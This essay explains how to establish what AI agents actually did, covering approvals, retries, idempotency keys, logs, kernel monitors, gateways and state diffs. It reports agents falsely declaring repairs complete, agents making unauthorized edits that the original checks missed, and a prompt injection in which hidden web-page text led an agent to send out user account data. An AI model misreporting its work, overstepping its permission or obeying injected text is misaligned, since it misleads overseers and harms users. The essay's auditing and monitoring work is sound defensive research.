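South and colleagues give an invented example of a doctor who uses a text-only agent for diagnostic recommendations. The agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use everything a doctor can, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, and the doctor overlooks it. If the doctor then approves a treatment, the record may show that a qualified person approved an accurately described action but omit the most important fact, which is that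 the agent didn't use the video.

As Zhao points out, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), but a log of approvals is not evidence that they can do either.

Other records give limited evidence of what the approver understood. If someone approved a 40-page contract two seconds after it appeared, they almost certainly didn't read it then. But ten minutes on the page doesn't establish that they understood it, or even that they were at their desk. A policy can more usefully require steps that leave evidence, such as displaying the recipient and amount in plain language, or making the approver open an attachment before they can approve. An investigator can check whether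 these steps happened and treat the approver's understanding as a separate, less certain question.

### One action at a time or a batch

When a person approves every action separately, they see the exact arguments, know the circumstances at the time and can stop after the first mistake. Each approval can also have its own hash, so matching it to an executed action is simple.

People who approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them. Zhao warns that approving every action may invite automation bias, and recommends that a person approve a scoped batch through the authorization server rather than confirm each action in the agent's interface. An auditor can still test whether each executed action falls within the grant.

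Whether batch approval helps catch mistakes depends on whether the shop can tell in advance which refunds are likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 refunds are wrong. A supervisor who hurries through all of them and notices 30% of the mistakes catches 3. If the supervisor instead approves 950 routine refunds as a batch, they have time to examine the other 50 carefully and notice 90% of the mistakes among them. They catch about 7 if the 50 include 8 of the wrong refunds, but fewer than 3 if the 50 include only 3, which is slightly worse than hurrying through everything.

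A supervisor can approve a batch of refunds as a list or as a rule. With a list of twelve refunds, the supervisor can see every order and amount, and the server can tie the approval to those details. With a rule such as "any late-order refund under $50 this week", the supervisor gives approval before anyone knows which refunds it will cover. The payment service can check the amount and date, but it needs delivery records to check whether an order was late. A mistake in the rule also affects every refund made under it, so this kind of approval should expire quickly and be easy to withdraw.

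For small, similar refunds that the shop can reverse, approving a batch with a limit on the total seems better. Large or irreversible actions should each be approved individually, on a display that the agent does not control.

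## What was executed and what it caused

The supervisor may approve the lamp refund with the correct order number and amount, but that doesn't establish that the customer got the money. An executed action is the operation a system carried out, with its actual arguments, target and time. Its effect is the change it caused in the world or in a system's state.

People use the word "done" for any of five events between the instruction and the effect:

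| Event | In the refund | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The harness transmits the request | The harness's log |
| Received | The request reaches the payment service | An acknowledgement, or an entry in the service's own log |
| Accepted | The service checks the request and agrees to process it | A reply such as "pending", with a reference number |
| Carried out | The service makes the refund | An entry in the service's transaction records |
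| Effect present | The customer's balance includes the $40 | A reading of the account, with the time of the reading |

Evidence that a later event happened normally establishes that the earlier ones did too, but evidence of an earlier event does not establish that the later ones followed. The operators at Three Mile Island took the valve light as evidence of the last event when it was evidence only of the first.

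Something other than the agent's refund may have caused the change in the last row. If an employee had already refunded the lamp by hand, the customer's balance would include the $40 even if the agent's refund had failed. To connect the effect with the action, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both records, such as the payment service's reference number.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) distinguish the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent receives a reply about it. They argue that most agent software assumes the two always agree. The assumption fails most obviously when no reply arrives.

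### When the reply never arrives

The harness sends the refund request, waits 30 seconds for a reply and gives up, which programmers call a timeout. Three different histories fit what it has observed:

- The refund never ran, perhaps because the network lost the request.
- The refund ran, but the network lost the reply.
- The request is still in a queue somewhere, and the refund will run later.

According to *Advanced error handling*, Stripe's guide for developers who use its payment service, someone whose connection fails might not know whether Stripe received or executed the request. Stripe also advises developers to treat a reply with code 500, which signals a server fault, as "indeterminate", because the operation might have taken effect despite the error.

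Whether a second attempt pays twice depends on the service. If the lamp was the customer's whole purchase, the service may refuse to refund the same payment again. But suppose the customer bought it as part of a $150 order, so a second $40 refund would go through. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out the possible outcomes for four software tasks, and the same reasoning gives these totals for the refund:

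| What the harness does next | First request never ran | First request ran, reply lost | First request runs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries as a new request | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Retries in a way the service recognizes as a repeat | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Does not retry | $0 | $40 | $40 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that the repeat will have no additional effect, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't produce one later. They judge the decision separately from its outcome. In 11 of 40 decisions in one test, the model GPT-5.6 Luna chose to retry with a key that gave no protection against duplicates. Each of those retries would have produced the correct result if the first attempt had failed and a duplicate if it had not. An investigator who finds a single refund after an unprotected retry therefore can't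 conclude that the retry was safe.

It may seem that the harness could simply check the account and retry only if the refund is missing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work:

1. Suppose the first request never ran. A system that is certain to complete the refund within ten minutes must send a second request within those ten minutes.
2. Now suppose that the first request is in a queue and will run after eleven minutes. For the first ten minutes, every check gives the same answer as before.
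3. The system decides only from what it observes, so it sends the second request in this case too.
4. The first request then runs, and the customer gets $80.

If the system knows the longest time a request can remain in progress, it can avoid this by waiting that long before checking. Li tested waiting in a simulation. When requests ran 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before the check led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait led to exactly one execution in only 84%.

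Li also measured how often agents make the mistake across 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks, comparing each run with a complete list of the effects that had occurred. Under the instructions, every action was to happen exactly once. Six leading models produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs when the action had finished and only the reply was missing, since they usually checked first. The rate rose to 56% when the action was still in progress. It was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because the agent then received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

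These models duplicated 13% of the actions they couldn't check at all, compared with about 30% of the unprotected actions they could check. They usually asked a human operator about the actions they couldn't check, and the operator could find out what had happened. For the others, they relied on a check that they sometimes made too early.

### Idempotency keys and commit records

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, and sending an email is not. An idempotency key gives this property to operations that lack it:

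1. Before the first attempt, the harness generates a unique string and attaches it to the request.
2. The payment service carries out the refund and stores the key with the result.
3. If the harness gets no reply, it sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without making another refund.

Stripe also compares the arguments and returns an error if they have changed, according to its *Idempotent requests*, so the harness can't reuse the key for a $65 refund. This protection expires: the first version of Stripe's programming interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and may treat a later request with the same key as new. The billing company Chargebee recognizes repeats for only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells developers to stop retrying and check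 its records to find out what happened.

In Li's experiments, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every operation that needed a key accepted one. In the tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

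An investigator counting actions has to take idempotency keys into account. Three log entries for a $40 refund may represent one refund if they share a key, or three if their keys differ. This version of Stripe's interface also stores a 500 error and returns it again for the same key, so five identical errors could be copies of one reply to a request that did take effect.

A key prevents a second refund, but it doesn't show whether the first one happened. The payment service's database usually does. A refund changes at least two entries, lowering the shop's balance and raising the customer's. A database can group these changes into a transaction, which either commits, making all of them permanent, or rolls back, leaving none. Many databases write a commit record to a log before they report success, and after a crash they restore only the transactions that have a commit record.

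A commit record that contains the refund's reference number is strong evidence that the service carried out the refund in its own database. If there is no such record, the refund may still be in a queue. The record doesn't cover anything outside the database. If the service then has to instruct a bank to move the money, the bank can still reject the instruction.

### Orders and fills in trading

Stock traders have to distinguish between the same events many times a day, because an exchange can accept an order without trading any shares. Investors, brokers and exchanges commonly use a standard message format called FIX (Financial Information eXchange). The investor sends an order, and the broker or exchange answers with execution reports.

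An execution report does not always describe an execution. Its ExecType field gives the reason for the report. In *Execution Report Message Fields*, part of the exchange operator Cboe's technical specification, one ExecType value means only that the exchange has acknowledged a new order. Other values mean that a trade has completed some or all of the order, which is called a fill.

Suppose an investor orders 1,000 shares. The exchange finds sellers for 300 shares at $20.00 and later for 200 at $20.10, and the investor then cancels the rest. The reports would contain these figures:

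| Reason for the report | Latest fill (LastQty at LastPx) | Total filled (CumQty) | Still open (LeavesQty) | Average price (AvgPx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order acknowledged | None | 0 | 1,000 | None |
| Partial fill | 300 at $20.00 | 300 | 700 | $20.00 |
| Partial fill | 200 at $20.10 | 500 | 500 | $20.04 |
| Order cancelled | None | 500 | 0 | $20.04 |

While the order is open, the remaining quantity equals the ordered quantity minus the filled quantity:

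LeavesQty = OrderQty − CumQty

After the second fill, the formula gives 1,000 − 500 = 500. The FIX reference from the trading software company B2BITS lists this as the general rule, with exceptions for orders that are no longer active. In the last row, the open quantity is zero, although the exchange filled only half the order. Anyone who saw only the zero and applied the formula would wrongly conclude that the investor had bought all 1,000 shares.

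The codes also differ between companies. Cboe uses separate ExecType values for partial and complete fills. BitGo's *Orders FIX*, the equivalent document from a cryptocurrency company, uses one value for both and directs readers to check the order's status and remaining quantity to see whether it is still active.

The broker or exchange assigns each execution report an identifier, so an investor can match its own copy with the other party's records. A reported fill may not be final, because a later FIX report can cancel or correct it.

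### Knight Capital's 212 orders

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed U.S. shares. On 1 August 2012, its software lost track of how much of its customers' orders it had already filled. This account follows the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

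Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. A function in the router called Power Peg originally counted the shares filled for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program but didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

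In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to begin. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody noticed. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It sent child orders continuously because the count that would have stopped it was no longer there.

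The SEC gives these figures:

- 212 parent orders from customers
- over 4 million executions, in 154 stocks
- more than 397 million shares
- approximately 45 minutes
- a loss of more than $460 million

This is roughly 19,000 executions for each customer order, and nearly 1,500 every second. By the time the trading stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. The SEC's press release describes more than 4 million orders rather than executions. Both figures could be correct, because one order can have several fills or none.

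The fills were real, and an investigator who checked any one of them against its child order might have found nothing wrong. The error appeared only when someone added up the fills for a parent order. If a parent order was for 1,000 shares and its child orders had already bought 1,000, there were none left to buy. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were full, but the router never received this information. The SEC found that Knight lacked sufficient controls on the router's output, such as a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

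When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in a holding account for executions that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the position passed it. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell what was causing the increase. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

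### A repair that lasted less than a second

Knight's staff could see an effect but didn't know its cause. An agent can know what it changed, see the intended effect, and still be wrong to report success. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks in which agents repair faults in working business software. They ran a separate stress test to see whether a false report of success could get past their checks.

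In the stress test, a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once every second, so no repair could last. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault. In 17 runs, it reported success 11 times and failure 6 times. In another 17 runs without the outside process, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly every time.

Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent ran a test write to the database, and it succeeded. The test was genuine, but it happened in the brief interval before the fault returned. Checks of the software's actual behavior rejected all 11 reports. Fu and colleagues present this as evidence about their checks rather than about agents. The experiment used one agent configuration and one deliberately impossible task, so 11 out of 17 isn't an estimate of how often agents make false reports.

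The test shows why a claim about an effect should include a time. It was true that the database accepted a write at 10:00:00, but not that the database was repaired. An agent often checks its work immediately after making a change, when a temporary repair is most likely to look permanent. Repeating the check may not help if all the repetitions fall within the same second.

How long to keep checking depends on what could undo the effect. In the ordinary Incident-Arena tasks, the software must work correctly under fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes. The checks also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, which can catch problems that waiting alone would miss, such as a setting that disappears at the next restart. In the main experiment of 3,000 runs, 782 failures involved a change that was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a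 restart or the next trigger. No test can prove that a repair will last forever, so a policy should state how long the effect must persist and which events it must survive.

Reversing an action's effect doesn't change the fact that the action was executed. If the payment service issues two $40 refunds instead of one and someone takes back the extra $40, the final balance is correct, but the service still executed both refunds. Li counts such cases as duplicates even when the agent later corrects them. An investigator who had only a state diff, a list of differences between the account before and after the run, would miss the second refund.

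### Omissions, partial execution and delegated actions

An omission usually leaves no log entry, because there was no operation to record. To establish an omission, an investigator needs to know what should have happened and by when. If the shop had to refund the lamp by Friday, a missing refund isn't yet an omission on Thursday, but on Saturday the investigator can establish one if the refund is absent from a payment record that would have contained it.

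Sometimes an omission can be seen in the state of the system afterward. At Knight, the technician did not copy the code to the eighth server, and anyone who compared the eight servers could have found that it was missing. The SEC noted that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

People assessing how well an agent handles timeouts also have to count omissions. An agent that never retries will never cause a duplicate, but some customers won't get their refunds. Liu and colleagues therefore score duplicates and omissions separately.

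Some actions are only partly executed. Suppose the agent sends a batch of twelve refunds, and the connection fails after the payment service has completed six. It is accurate to report that the service completed six of the twelve and to list which ones, while "the batch failed" and "the batch ran" are both misleading. The agent should then send only the other six, since repeating the whole batch could pay half the customers twice.

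A check that looks only for a record can easily miss partial execution. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to enter an invoice in a database. The invoice row might exist but lack the amount, so their check required a row with the correct invoice number and amount. The check could return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" matters because a database can take time to show a recent change, so a row that isn't visible yet may still have been entered.

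Agents often declare a repair complete after doing only part of it. In Incident-Arena's twelve tasks with several faults, there were 595 runs in which the agent carried out some but not all of the actions in the reference solution. The agent declared the repair complete in 549 of these runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

When an action is delegated, one instruction can lead to many operations by different parties. Knight's customers placed the parent orders, the router created the child orders, and the trading venues executed them. The statement "Knight executed the order" doesn't show which of these steps someone has checked. A better record would give every child order the identifier of its parent, so an investigator could add up the fills and compare the total with what the customer ordered.

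Software can also repeat a model's calls without the model's involvement. In one of Li's experiments, a layer between the agent and the services retried failed calls up to three times without reporting the retries to the model. The share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The model's transcript could show one tool call when the service had carried out two operations, so an investigator would need the service's records to find the second.

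## Logs, transaction records and machine state

One tool call can lead to far more than a single repeated refund. Suppose the shop's agent writes a short script that refunds every order on a list of late orders, then runs it with one tool call. If the list has twelve orders, the harness logs one call, but the payment service makes twelve refunds.

Five kinds of digital record could help an investigator find out what the script did. This table starts with the one closest to the agent:

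| Record | Who writes it | Typical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Harness trace | The software that runs the agent | Instruction, model output, tool name, arguments, reply, time |
| Operating-system events | A monitor attached to the operating system | Program, the program that started it, file or network address, success or failure, time |
| Gateway or authorization-server log | A checkpoint that calls pass through, or the server that issues permissions | Call and policy decision, or approver, scope and expiry time |
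| Transaction record | The receiving system, such as the payment service | Reference number, account, amount, status, time |
| Machine state | Whoever copies the files or database before and after the run | Contents at two moments |

Records further down the table are usually harder for the agent to alter, but they contain less about why it acted.

### The harness trace

Only the harness trace normally contains the instruction, the model's output and the replies the model received, so an investigator needs it to explain why the agent wrote a script. It is also the record that developers most often describe. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, but a validator independent of the agent in only 4. They chose documents for their technical detail,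 so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't describe in public.

A trace covers only the software that programmers have set up to report to it. In the script example, the harness reports the call that started the script and the text that came back, which may be only "done". If the harness logs complete arguments, the trace also includes the script. But the script refunds whatever orders are on the list when it runs, so the investigator would also need the list as it was at that moment.

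### What the operating system can add

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network without going through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor attached to the kernel can therefore record what the script did even if the harness logged nothing. But it records only events like "process 4127 opened late_orders.csv", not their purpose. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent writing a harmless data script and a hijacked agent writing a malicious one can look identical at this level.

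Their monitoring tool, AgentSight, matches these events with the model's text. It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. It works in five steps:

1. Capture the model traffic. Agents usually exchange encrypted messages with their models. AgentSight attaches a probe to the encryption software and copies the text before encryption or after decryption.
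2. Capture kernel events. Other probes record when programs start, open files and connect to the network.
3. Discard unrelated activity. AgentSight tracks which program started which, and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
4. Link the text to the events. AgentSight compares their ancestry, timing and arguments. It looks for events from the agent's descendants that closely follow a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both.
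5. Interpret the result. A second AI model reads the linked record, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

Suppose the model's response contains a command to run "refund_late.py", and 200 milliseconds later a program started by the harness opens a file with that name. Process ancestry, timing and arguments all link the program's action to the response. But if the script takes ten minutes to process a long list, most of its refunds fall outside the time window, and their amounts come from the list rather than the model's response. Ancestry would still link the refunds to the agent, but if the agent had received several instructions by then, it wouldn't show which one led to them.

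Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". This seems too strong, because they also describe the linking as heuristic and don't report how often it is wrong.

Monitoring with AgentSight slowed a coding agent by an average of 2.9% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who ran each of three tasks three times with the tool and three times without it. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository. With so few runs, the differences between tasks may be partly noise.

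Zheng and colleagues also present three case studies. In the first, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model identified an attack. In the other two, AgentSight found an agent repeating the same failed web search and a team of six coding agents delaying one another by competing for files. These cases show that the method can work, but not how many attacks it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm, because the researchers did not test it on a larger set of harmful and harmless runs.

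### Programs that exist for milliseconds

A program may start and finish within milliseconds, before a monitor that checks the computer at intervals can notice it. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by recording events in the kernel as they happen and marking everything the agent may have influenced. The marks spread according to four rules:

- A program inherits the mark of the program that started it.
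- A marked program that writes to a file marks the file.
- A program that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked program ends, the program that started it becomes marked too.

The connection to the agent therefore remains after the short-lived program ends. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file, and a separate program on the same computer read it later. Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from inside agent software, did not record the later read because nobody had set up the other program to report to it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on two types of processor. In a separate stress test, it slowed the computers by 0.2% to 3.5%.

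The researchers designed the chain of events in advance, so the perfect score shows that the marking follows its rules, but not how well it would work on an agent's less predictable activity. The rules also deliberately overstate the agent's influence. A parent program becomes marked even if it never uses anything its child produced, so a mark means only that the agent may have affected something. Cui and colleagues note that the tool covers programs and ordinary files but not all kernel activity, and that marks on files don't survive a restart. Unlike AgentSight, the tool doesn't record the model's text, so it can't connect an event to an instruction.

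### Gateways and authorization servers

A gateway checks an action before it happens. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe one called Aegis, which several of them helped develop. Aegis receives each tool call before the harness carries it out, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Its log contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set chosen by its developers and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

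A gateway log can include attempts that never reached the receiving system. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. The mail server records only one ordinary email. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or kept trying until something got through.

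How much a gateway can record depends on where it is. A gateway that checks tool calls, as Aegis does, would record a single call to run the refund script, while one on the network path between the shop and the payment service could record all twelve refund requests.

An authorization server's log records the permissions it issued, but not what the agent did with them, which has to be established from other records. If the server issued a one-hour token for refunds, the log entry would be the same whether the agent made twelve refunds or none.

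### The receiving system's own record

The payment service's transaction record can settle how many refunds the service made, for how much and to which cards. The service needs accurate entries to balance its own accounts, and the agent usually can't edit them. For most questions about what an agent did to someone else's system, I would want an investigator to request that system's own record first.

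The payment service's record won't show why the refunds happened, and it may not show which agent made them. If three agents use the shop's account, every refund may appear only as the shop's. The shop can avoid this by attaching an identifier for the agent and session to each request, if the payment service can store it.

### Comparing the system before and after

An investigator can also ignore the log entries and use a state diff to compare the system's contents before and after a run. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, as Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found in tests of agents working with simulated business software. Each test followed the same procedure:

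1. Create a fresh database with known contents.
2. Let the agent attempt its task.
3. Copy the entire database before the test software deletes it.
4. Match each row with its original and list the differences, ignoring columns such as timestamps that change in every run.
5. Compare the differences with a list, written for that task, of what counts as damage.

An ordinary program makes the comparison without an AI model. A wrong result within the agent's permission counts as a failed task. A change counts as damage only if it is irreversible and outside the task's scope.

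In the main task, an agent had to stop before making a change that needed approval from a review board. The original test software checked whether a related incident had been reopened and whether the change request still had the correct status. Khurdi ran the task 80 times with three models held back for the final evaluation, and the state diffs showed damage in 20 runs. In 18 of these, the agent had left the status alone but edited something else, such as the description, the implementation plan or an incident note. The original checks scored all 18 as successes.

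The original checks passed a smaller proportion of damaging runs in larger samples, passing 19 of 39 across seven models and 21 of 58 across all the released results for the task. Of those 58, the checks passed all 21 that left the status unchanged and failed all 37 that changed it, because they could detect damage only in the places they were designed to examine.

Although the agent could change the description back, Khurdi treats the edit as irreversible damage because restoring the text doesn't supply the approval that the agent should have had. Some readers may prefer a milder word than "damage", but the agent still made an unauthorized change that the original checks missed.

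Khurdi acknowledges several limits. All the tests used one simulated environment, and the tasks were designed to produce damage often, so the results don't show how common damage is in real work. The severity score also ignores how many records changed. One agent reassigned 189 cases that it should not have touched, but the run received the lowest severity rating because that was the rating for reassigning a single case.

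A clean state diff also describes only one run. In an exploratory test, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 attempts at the main task, or about 16%. If runs are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no damage in k runs is

P(no damage in k runs) = (1 − p)^k

With p = 5/32, one run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. Khurdi's 95% confidence interval for p runs from 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 8 to 56.

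State diffs are harder to use outside a test. In a fresh database with one agent, any unexpected change almost certainly came from that agent. In the shop's live database, employees, customers and other programs make changes at the same time. A diff would show that twelve orders now have the status "refunded", but an investigator would need the transaction records to find out who refunded them.

### A minimum record for one action

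No single record contains everything an investigator needs, so it helps to decide in advance which fields the records must contain between them. Nian and colleagues describe each step of a run by its type, input, output, time and context, which includes the approval and the chain of parties behind the action. Dividing these into more specific fields gives the following minimum record for the $40 lamp refund:

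| Field | Entry for the refund | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A reference number that the shop and payment service share | Whether two entries describe the same refund |
| Actor | The agent, its software version and the session | Which agent acted |
| Origin | The employee's instruction and anyone who passed it on | Who started the process |
| Operation | Refund | What kind of action the agent took |
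| Target | The order number and card | Whether the refund was for the lamp or the desk |
| Arguments | $40 | Whether the amount was within the limit |
| Approval | The grant, approver, expiry time and policy version | Whether someone with authority said yes |
| Times | When the harness sent the request and when the service carried it out | Whether the approval was still valid |
| Reply | The message from the payment service | What information the model had when it continued |
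| Effect | The customer's balance before and after, with the time of each reading | Whether the money arrived |

The harness can supply most of these fields, but the approval should come from the authorization server and the execution time from the payment service. The policy version is easy to forget. If the shop raises its refund limit from $50 to $100 in April, an investigator looking at a $65 refund from March needs to know which limit applied.

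Leaving out one field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 1. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and R the set of fields that the records contain about the relevant steps. The records can decide whether the agent complied only if F is contained in R:

F ⊆ R

Suppose the rule is that no refund may exceed $100, so F contains only the amount. If no entry includes an amount, F is not contained in R and the verdict is "undecidable", however many entries the log has. Later analysis cannot recover the amount if it left no trace anywhere.

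Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It depends mostly on what "requires" means. Suppose a rule says that a refund must be at most $100 and have a supervisor's approval. The log shows a refund of $140 but has no approval field. Under the proposition the rule is undecidable, yet the amount alone proves a violation. Splitting the rule into one about amounts and one about approvals solves the problem. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, because an amount in one entry doesn't help with another entry that lacks it.

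*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents. It is an individual's submission to the IETF, not a standard, and the March version was due to expire on 29 September. Every entry would have to include an identifier, time, agent, software version, session, type of action, details, outcome and level of identity checking. Each entry would also refer to the previous one and contain its hash, which helps reveal later changes.

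For a tool call, however, the only compulsory details are the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. These fields don't directly show the amount, so an investigator could not check the $100 limit by reading them. If the investigator also had the payment service's record, they could take the amount from it and use the hash to confirm that the harness had sent the same arguments. The compulsory fields also don't include who approved the call.

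The proposed outcomes can also be ambiguous. "Success" means that the action "completed as intended", but the definition doesn't specify whose intention, so an accidental refund for the desk might count. "Timeout" means that the action exceeded its time limit, but the payment service may still have carried it out.

### Legal duties and unfinished standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

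These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these dates may not affect it.

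For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists the purposes logs should serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release, but not the fields they should contain. Two technical standards should make the duty more specific. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects logging to the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the published preview of that draft, includes sections on choosing which events to log, storing and protecting logs, and detecting substantial changes to a system.

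Neither standard was final in early June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national members can comment. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a temporary measure allows AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

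A standard would gain its full legal value only some time after publication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission submits a reference for the EU's Official Journal, and systems that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An earlier schedule in *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, from the standards publisher iTeh, gave 14 June 2027 as the European publication date for the international standard, which would be less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

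### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Six months may be too short for some disputes. If a customer discovers a wrong refund after eight months, the shop may have lawfully deleted the harness trace, while the payment service still has its transaction record. The investigator could then find out what the service did but not what the employee requested.

Keeping every record for longer means holding more private data. A complete trace can contain customers' messages, addresses and passwords, and a monitor that copies model traffic before encryption collects them in readable form. Data protection law generally requires organizations to limit the personal data they keep. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of the same record, linked by an action identifier. A customer might see only their own refund and how to challenge it, while an auditor sees the permission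 and policy behind it.

Sharif proposes protecting privacy by storing hashes instead of the original inputs and outputs. This works poorly when the possible values are easy to guess. If the only arguments are one of 10,000 known order numbers and an amount up to $100, there are about 100 million combinations, and a computer could hash them all within minutes. Both an investigator and someone who stole the log might recover a missing amount this way.

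Nian and colleagues mention redaction and restricted access as other options, but say they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. The shop could keep order numbers, amounts and approvals for several years and delete customers' messages after six months. An investigator could still check the $100 limit, but might not be able to tell whether the customer had complained about the lamp or the desk.

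## Sensors, video and recorders for physical actions

When a machine steers a car or aims a beam of radiation, the movement is recorded only if someone has fitted a sensor and connected it to a recorder. A refund, by contrast, leaves an entry in the payment service's accounts even if the shop deletes its own logs.

A recorder could keep four quantities between an instruction to a machine and its result. Suppose a car's software decides to turn the front wheels 5° to the left:

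- Setpoint: the target, 5°.
- Actuator command: the signal to the steering motor. A controller calculates it from the gap between the setpoint and the latest measured angle, many times a second.
- Measured position: the angle that a sensor on the steering gear reports, say 4.8°.
- Physical effect: the path the car takes. On ice it may slide straight ahead with its wheels at 4.8°.

The light at Three Mile Island showed only a command. A recorder that keeps both commands and measured positions can separate cases that would otherwise look the same:

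| Command | Measured movement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The actuator worked |
| Yes | No | The actuator jammed or had no power, or the sensor failed |
| No | Yes | A person or an outside force moved the part, or the sensor is wrong |
| No | No | The part stayed still, or it moved and the sensor missed it |

If the recorder kept only measurements, an investigator couldn't tell whether the software or the driver had turned the wheel.

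### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. MCAS did this when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

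Searchers recovered the flight data recorder's memory three days later. It held 1,790 parameters from 19 flights, including four kinds of reading that explain most of what happened:

| Recorded data | What it established about the last flight | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' electric trim inputs | At least 34 nose-up commands after the pilots last retracted the flaps | Whether the stabilizer moved |
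| Automatic trim commands | At least 26 nose-down commands in the same period | Why the software issued them |
| Stabilizer position | The tail responded to both, and ended close to its nose-down limit | Who or what had moved it |
| Left and right angle of attack | The readings stayed about 21° apart | Which sensor was wrong |

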